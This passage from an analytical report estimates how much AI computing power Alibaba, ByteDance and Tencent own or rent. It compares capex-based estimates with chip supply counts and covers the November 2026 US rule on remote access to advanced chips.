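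However, Chinese companies could rarely use this advantage to increase their own holdings. The United States already required a license to sell Blackwell chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even for a data center in another country. Foreign suppliers could buy the chips at ordinary prices and pass on much of the benefit through the rent. An estimate of holdings should therefore use Blackwell prices only if there is evidence that the Chinese company bought the chips.

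### ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can access about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than a third of its national total of 2.8 million. The estimate covers every Chinese user, including startups, and doesn't show how much Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each rent.

The number comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk assigned a range of possible sizes to each known group of foreign data centers, based on tender documents and other reports. The groups include the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and sites in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. A few, such as the one for the AI company INF Tech, have confirmed GPU counts and so get narrow ranges. The simulation draws a size from each range, adds up the sizes, and multiplies the sum by a factor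 to account for undiscovered access.

That factor is the weakest input because there can be little direct evidence for it. If the known clusters added up to 700,000 H100e (an invented figure), raising the factor from 1.2 to 1.8 would raise the result from 840,000 to 1.26 million. The size of the Johor cluster is the largest single uncertainty. ChinaTalk also heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking smaller cloud companies for compute, but couldn't establish how many of those companies agreed. The four major American cloud providers wouldn't reveal what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies.

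The estimate may also be out of date. It treats H200 orders as pending, so it predates the first deliveries in August 2026. Epoch AI counts another 302,000 H100e at the DayOne campus between April and October. If most of that is for ByteDance, the total for remote access could now be well above a million.

Chinese companies can probably use this compute for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disputes the point in a comment on the article, and the objection seems right. During training, chips mainly exchange data with other chips in the same data center, so their distance from the engineers matters little. The reader thinks Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Recent events also suggest that companies do train models remotely. AsiaOne reports that after the United States restricted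 remote access, the Chinese startup Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot AI warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months.

### The US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US rules were much stricter about shipping chips to China than about letting Chinese companies use them elsewhere. In January, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) opened sales to China only for chips up to about the level of the H200, but Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad.

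A rule that took effect on November 19 largely closes that route unless the supplier gets a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the main test in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies need a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A Singapore subsidiary such as Spring therefore doesn't avoid the rule.

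Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and about 750 H100s reach the threshold. Nscale's 2,000 B200s exceed it almost sevenfold, and Aolani's full cluster would exceed it 120-fold. Suppliers can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several small sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share work as a single system.

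The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data center that was providing significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. If it continues without one, it may face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable.

A separate rule requires a license for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts customers with American headquarters, such as Oracle, but Oracle is still subject to the rule on serving Chinese companies. Aolani could need a license under both rules.

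#### What the companies expect

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the curbs were an obstacle for every Chinese company and that Tencent's next model might take longer, according to Zheng. He expects Chinese chips to be sufficient for inference. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, had not yet seen any harm to Tencent's cloud business.

Alibaba expects a more visible effect. Eddie Wu reportedly took the new rules and supply uncertainty into account when he set a target of 30–45% growth in cloud revenue for the next year. Cloud revenue grew by 53% in the latest quarter. Wu also told analysts that Chinese computing power was developing faster than Alibaba had expected and would make up a growing share of the computing power it uses, according to Yicai Global.

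AsiaOne reported that all three companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much of their Nvidia budgets to move to Chinese suppliers. ByteDance did not comment.

Lenders have reacted too. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centers serving the three companies are delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. Bloomberg didn't report any cancellations.

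### When rent becomes capex

If Chinese companies replace rented foreign chips with Chinese ones they own, their capex and holdings will rise even if the computing power they use stays the same. If the 100,000 chips in Tencent's Oracle contract are worth 1 H100e each, Tencent would need 250,000 Chinese chips at 0.4 H100e each to replace them. At 120,000 yuan each, the chips alone would cost 30 billion yuan, and the total with the rest of the servers and networking would be about 53 billion. Tencent would stop paying about 9.5 billion yuan a year in rent and add 53 billion to its capex, most of it probably within a year or two.

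The 250,000 additional accelerators would only replace computing power Tencent had lost, but an analyst who looked only at capex might conclude that its computing power had grown by 100,000 H100e.

Tencent may not be able to spend that much, or to find that many chips while Chinese production is limited. If it spent only one year's rent on Chinese hardware, it would get about 45,000 accelerators, equivalent to 18,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what it had been renting.

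The shift could also happen without a rise in total spending. One of AsiaOne's sources expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027, while Tencent's management expects cash capex to stay near its peak. Both could be right if "overall spending" includes compute prepayments, which management expects to decline. Tencent could also spend some of the money on renting chips from Chinese cloud companies. That rent would still not count as capex, and the new chips would belong to the cloud companies.

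## Comparing the results with estimates from chip sales

Another way to estimate China's chips is from the supply side, by adding up the accelerators that Nvidia, Huawei and others sold or made. This method doesn't require knowing what share of capital spending goes to chips, but it often requires a price per chip. For example, Epoch AI divided the $390 million of MI308X sales to China that AMD disclosed for 2025 by an assumed $12,000 per chip to get 32,500 chips. Huawei doesn't publish comparable revenue figures, so estimates of its chips come from analysts and press reports about production.

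### The main counts

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Nvidia has officially sold China 400,000 H100e since 2022. ChinaTalk's count from early 2026 covers more kinds of chips:

| Part of the count | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
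| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Only the first three rows, which total about 1.8 million H100e, are comparable with holdings. Huawei's 1.25 million Ascend chips account for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese-made chips. The other Chinese makers sold almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but these provide only 204,000 H100e, or 0.17 per chip.

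The two figures for legal purchases are close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a more independent source, a Chinese government speech. According to the speech, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit numbers. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

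### How analysts estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two calculations to estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate of smuggling starts from the export side. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, about half of them in a single American case involving servers made by Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, or 300,000 at 50%. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e.

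The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it puts at about 18% of the total. This gives a median of 700,000 chips.

ChinaTalk's lower figure builds on a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, in which Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI's two-year total of 466,000 chips is 23% above ChinaTalk's 378,000, but the gap widens to 47% in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

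Customs records offer some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth about $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

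### Double counting and omissions

Adding ChinaTalk's total to the holdings of American companies would count the rented chips twice. Some chips may also be counted twice within ChinaTalk's total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, allegedly imported about 50,000 more chips than it has in its data centers. If those chips are still in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers, they are rented, not smuggled.

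ChinaTalk's count leaves out the smallest Chinese chipmakers and the H200 orders that were pending at the time, and its figures for several other makers stop in mid-2025. On the other hand, it doesn't subtract chips that have failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, which would overstate customers' holdings if Huawei has unsold stock.

These differences help explain why published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%. The 5% figure covers official Nvidia and AMD sales plus Huawei's chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling adds about 3 percentage points. In a newer estimate from October 2026, based on customs data, it found that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in China. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million is 14% of a world total of 20 million, or 9% without rented chips.

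### How many chips could China get in 2026?

The counts above mostly stop at the end of 2025, so comparing them with 2026 capex requires a forecast. In an informal forecast from earlier in 2026, China acquires 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year (90% range: 150,000 to 600,000). At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 800,000 H100e (375,000 to 1.5 million). The forecast excludes rented chips.

Legally imported H200s were forecast to make up about 60% of the total, or 480,000 H100e, which now looks much too high. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that H200 sales to Chinese customers were under 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data center revenue in the quarter to July. At $20,000 per chip, that is fewer than 45,000 chips. Nvidia sold at most 120,000 more in the next quarter, then stopped shipping. H200 sales therefore came to at most about 165,000 chips, a third of the forecast.

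The forecast for Huawei was too low. It put Ascend production at about 200,000 H100e in 2026, limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators in the first half of the year alone, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Even if all were old 910Bs, at 0.34 H100e each, they would total 194,000 H100e.

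IDC's percentages imply that China received about 2 million accelerators in those six months. Chinese companies other than Huawei supplied up to 740,000 of them. T-Head's 7% share is about 140,000 chips. Adding these to ChinaTalk's earlier count of 470,000 gives 610,000, reasonably close to the 560,000 that T-Head had reportedly shipped by July.

A rough update of the forecast uses twice IDC's half-year figures for Chinese chips. It counts each Huawei chip as 0.5 H100e, about the value for an Ascend 950, and each of the other Chinese chips as 0.17 H100e, the average from ChinaTalk's count.

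| Source of chips in 2026 | Forecast, H100e | Update, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H200s sold officially | 480,000 | up to 165,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 570,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | – | 250,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 120,000 | left out |
| Total | 800,000 | about 1 million |

Doubling the half-year figure gives 1.14 million chips for Huawei, which may be an underestimate because production was growing during the year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the American think tank CFR, used a much higher figure, 2 million, as a very aggressive upper case for 2026.

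#### The unexplained Nvidia chips

The update also leaves out the largest number in IDC's report, the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC counted these shipments even though Epoch AI recorded no H20 purchases in the previous quarter and the first H200s arrived only in August. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC doesn't specify which products it counted, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300.

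If the chips were all B300s, they would amount to 1.7 million H100e, more than the rest of the year's supply. That is hard to believe, because Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 280,000 chips of all types in 2025.

IDC is more likely to be counting weaker data center cards that Epoch AI leaves out. IDC's figure of 678,000 was 44% lower than a year earlier, so it must have counted about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of $4.4 billion in H20 purchases for the first quarter of 2025 would correspond to only about 370,000 chips, and the United States restricted the H20 early in the second quarter. The gap between the two sources therefore existed before the current shortage. If each unexplained chip has the same computing power as an H20, or 0.15 H100e, these chips would add only about 200,000 H100e over a full year.

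### The budget test

To compare the three companies' estimated spending on accelerators with the chips available, the table uses group-wide capex for calendar 2026, excluding rent and Tencent's compute prepayments. Alibaba's figure includes half of the 52 billion yuan estimated for October 2025 to March 2026, and uses the average of the second and third quarters of 2026 as an estimate for the fourth. Alibaba's and Tencent's figures are still inconsistent because Alibaba reports cash paid and Tencent reports assets added.

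| Company | Capex in 2026, yuan | Chip share | Spent on accelerators, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 203 billion | 28% | 56 billion |
| ByteDance | 270 billion | 53% | 143 billion |
| Tencent | 231 billion | 35% | 81 billion |
| Total | 704 billion | 40% | 280 billion |

At 6.75 yuan to the dollar, 280 billion yuan is $41.5 billion. With the prices and speeds used for each company, that amount would buy about 2.5 million accelerators, equal to 950,000 H100e. The three companies alone would then have bought more than the forecast for all of China, and nearly all of the updated supply.

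Other organizations buy chips too, so this can't be right. The size of the discrepancy is easier to judge as a price:

price per H100e = spending on accelerators ÷ (national supply × the companies' share of it)

| National supply in 2026 | Price if the three bought everything | Price if they bought 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 375,000 H100e (low forecast) | $111,000 | $184,000 |
| 800,000 H100e (central forecast) | $52,000 | $86,000 |
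| 1 million H100e (update) | $41,000 | $69,000 |
| 1.5 million H100e (high forecast) | $28,000 | $46,000 |

The capex estimates assume a price of about $44,000 per H100e. With the updated supply and a 60% share, the companies would have to pay $69,000 per H100e, over 50% more. That is about double the reported price of Huawei's 910C and near the bottom of the range for the H20.

The result of the test is different when measured in chips instead of H100e. If IDC's Nvidia chips are included and the second half of the year matches the first, China's supply in 2026 is just over 4 million accelerators. A 60% share is about 2.5 million, the same as the capex estimate. The exact match is luck, but the closeness of the two numbers suggests the capex estimates may have the number of chips roughly right but assume too high a speed for each one. If the extra Nvidia chips are as weak as H20s, the average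 chip in the national supply is worth about 0.29 H100e, compared with the 0.4 assumed for purchased chips.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Each row below changes one assumption from the case that requires $69,000 per H100e.

| Change | Price needed per H100e |
|---|---|
| ByteDance's chip share is 38%, not 53% | $59,000 |
| ByteDance's capex is 160 or 470 billion yuan | $55,000 or $95,000 |
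| A tenth or a quarter of the chip money is spent abroad | $62,000 or $52,000 |
| Huawei's chips average 0.77 or 0.34 H100e | $53,000 or $86,000 |
| IDC's Nvidia chips are added at 0.15 H100e each | $58,000 |
| Smuggling continues at the 2025 pace | $46,000 |
| Chinese buyers have paid for all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong | $48,000 |

Chip prices would have to be about 57% above the assumed level to close the gap on their own. Most of the price evidence dates from 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage, and the average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 had already risen by 26% that year. A large increase is therefore plausible, though 57% is a lot for companies that buy in bulk. Revenue and unit sales from the Chinese chipmakers would be better evidence than dealers' quotes. If revenue per chip jumped in 2026 while the chipmakers sold the same models, higher prices explain much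 of the gap.

More spending on CPUs and buildings could explain the whole gap only if accelerators made up 25% of the three companies' combined capex instead of 40%. ByteDance matters most because its leaked chip budget accounts for half the money in the test. If that budget includes whole servers, not just chips, correcting it closes about two-fifths of the gap. Company accounts that separated AI servers from ordinary ones would show the true share, and sales of server CPUs in China would at least show whether CPU purchases had surged.

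The test already excludes Tencent's 137 billion yuan of compute prepayments, so they can't explain the gap, and including them would widen it. Removing the 26 billion yuan that Alibaba apparently paid ahead of delivery in April–June lowers the required price by only about $2,000. The H200s in Hong Kong could matter far more. At $20,000 each, 600,000 of them would cost $12 billion, over a quarter of the three companies' chip spending. However, Nvidia's reported sales are too small to account for that many chips, and nobody has established who paid for them. Large deliveries without matching new capex would suggest that the companies had paid earlier.

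Chips that a Chinese company owns at foreign sites, such as in Malaysia, appear in its capex but may not appear in a count of shipments to China. A reasonable guess is that a tenth of the spending goes to foreign sites, which would explain about a quarter of the gap between the two estimates. A breakdown of fixed assets by country would be the best evidence of the actual share.

**Unrecorded imports.** Adding smuggled chips at the 2025 pace nearly closes the gap on paper. But the large companies have other ways to get computing power, and much of the known smuggling went through small dealers, so assigning 60% of smuggled chips to these three companies would be a mistake. Mismatched customs records, like those for Malaysia, could show whether the smuggling continued but wouldn't identify the final buyers.

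The supply estimates may be wrong, as counts of Chinese chips have been far off before. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman cited reports that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000 Ascends in 2025, or 600,000 over two years. ChinaTalk later counted 1.25 million, about twice as many. If Huawei's chips in 2026 were mostly 910Cs, the required price would fall to $53,000 with the same number of chips sold. A breakdown of IDC's count by model would resolve this question and the one about Nvidia's chips.

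Several explanations together could account for the gap between the budget and the supply. The two match at about $53,000 per H100e if ByteDance's chip share is 38%, a tenth of the three companies' chip spending goes abroad, and prices are 20% higher than assumed.

If ByteDance spent the $70 billion in its leaked 2026 budget and put 53% of it into chips in China, the three companies would need to pay $95,000 per H100e, close to the H20's highest price. Either ByteDance spent less than $70 billion, a smaller share went to chips, or much of the money went abroad.

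### Dividing a national total among companies

Even perfectly accurate sales figures wouldn't show how many chips Tencent owns, because IDC breaks down the market by seller, Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together, and the large customers in Nvidia's filings are often server assemblers.

Capex can fill part of this hole. If buyers pay similar prices per H100e, each one's share of the chips equals its share of all the money spent on them:

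company's chips = national supply × (its capex × its chip share) ÷ (the same product added up for all buyers)

The price cancels out, and so does any error that affects every buyer's chip share in the same proportion. The calculation still requires a spending total for the whole sector. Rhodium Group forecasts 932 billion yuan for 13 listed companies, and adding ByteDance's 270 billion brings the total to about 1.2 trillion. Alibaba and Tencent account for 434 billion of the listed companies' total, which leaves 498 billion for the other 11. If those 11 spend 30% of that on accelerators, their chip spending is 149 billion yuan, and chip spending by all 14 companies comes to about 429 billion.

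| Buyer | Share of chip spending | H100e, if supply is 1 million | H100e from its own capex estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 33% | 330,000 | 480,000 |
| Tencent | 19% | 190,000 | 270,000 |
| Alibaba | 13% | 130,000 | 200,000 |
| Other listed companies | 35% | 350,000 | – |

The three companies' combined share is 65%, but the list of buyers is incomplete. Beijing plans to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, an average of 400 billion a year. Some of this spending probably overlaps with the listed companies' capex, especially the capex of the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. If none of it overlapped and 30% went to accelerators, the three companies' share would fall to 51%. The 60% in the budget test is between these two figures.

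The telecom operators' ordinary capex also pays for mobile networks, so applying a technology company's chip share to it would overestimate how many chips they own. Baidu owns the chip designer Kunlunxin and, like Alibaba, can put its own chips into its data centers at cost, so a yuan of its capex buys more than the formula assumes. Banks, universities, local governments and startups also buy accelerators. Even Huawei keeps some of its output, since it has a large Ascend data center of its own in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, according to Epoch AI.

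An error in one buyer's estimated spending also changes the other buyers' shares, because the shares must add up to 100%. If ByteDance spent 470 billion yuan instead of 270 billion, its share would rise from 33% to 47%, and Tencent's would fall from 19% to 15% even though Tencent's spending stayed the same.

Known sales to particular customers can reduce the error. Analysts could assign Alibaba the Zhenwu chips it keeps, and Tencent the chips Enflame sells it directly, before dividing the rest. They would then have to subtract the cost of those chips from each company's budget to avoid counting the same money twice. Smuggled chips are better left out of the division, because there is no reason to think their buyers resemble the companies with the largest capex.

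### How much to trust each method

Counting sales has the advantage of setting a physical limit, because Tencent and ByteDance can't own chips that nobody made or brought into the country, however much money they have. The national total also has some support from a second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, which estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It reached almost the same total of 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared results only after finishing.

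That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The supply count alone ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the two medians could easily be close by chance. ChinaTalk is confident of its number only to within an order of magnitude. The total also includes rented compute, so the agreement doesn't directly test the estimate of what Chinese companies own.

Capital spending has the advantage of including chips whose sales go unreported, since the buyer still has to pay for them. An Ascend chip from an undisclosed production run and an Nvidia server from a foreign subsidiary both count toward the group's spending if the company buys them. Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital spending every quarter, often long before anyone can estimate the year's chip production. Of the two methods, only the one based on capital spending starts with an individual company.

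But the published accounts show only how much the companies spent in total. The 280 billion yuan in the budget test depends on three estimates of the share spent on chips, and about half of it comes from leaks about ByteDance. Where the two methods conflict, the supply count is the better guide to how much computing power the three companies could have bought inside China, and capex to how they divided it, particularly between Alibaba and Tencent.
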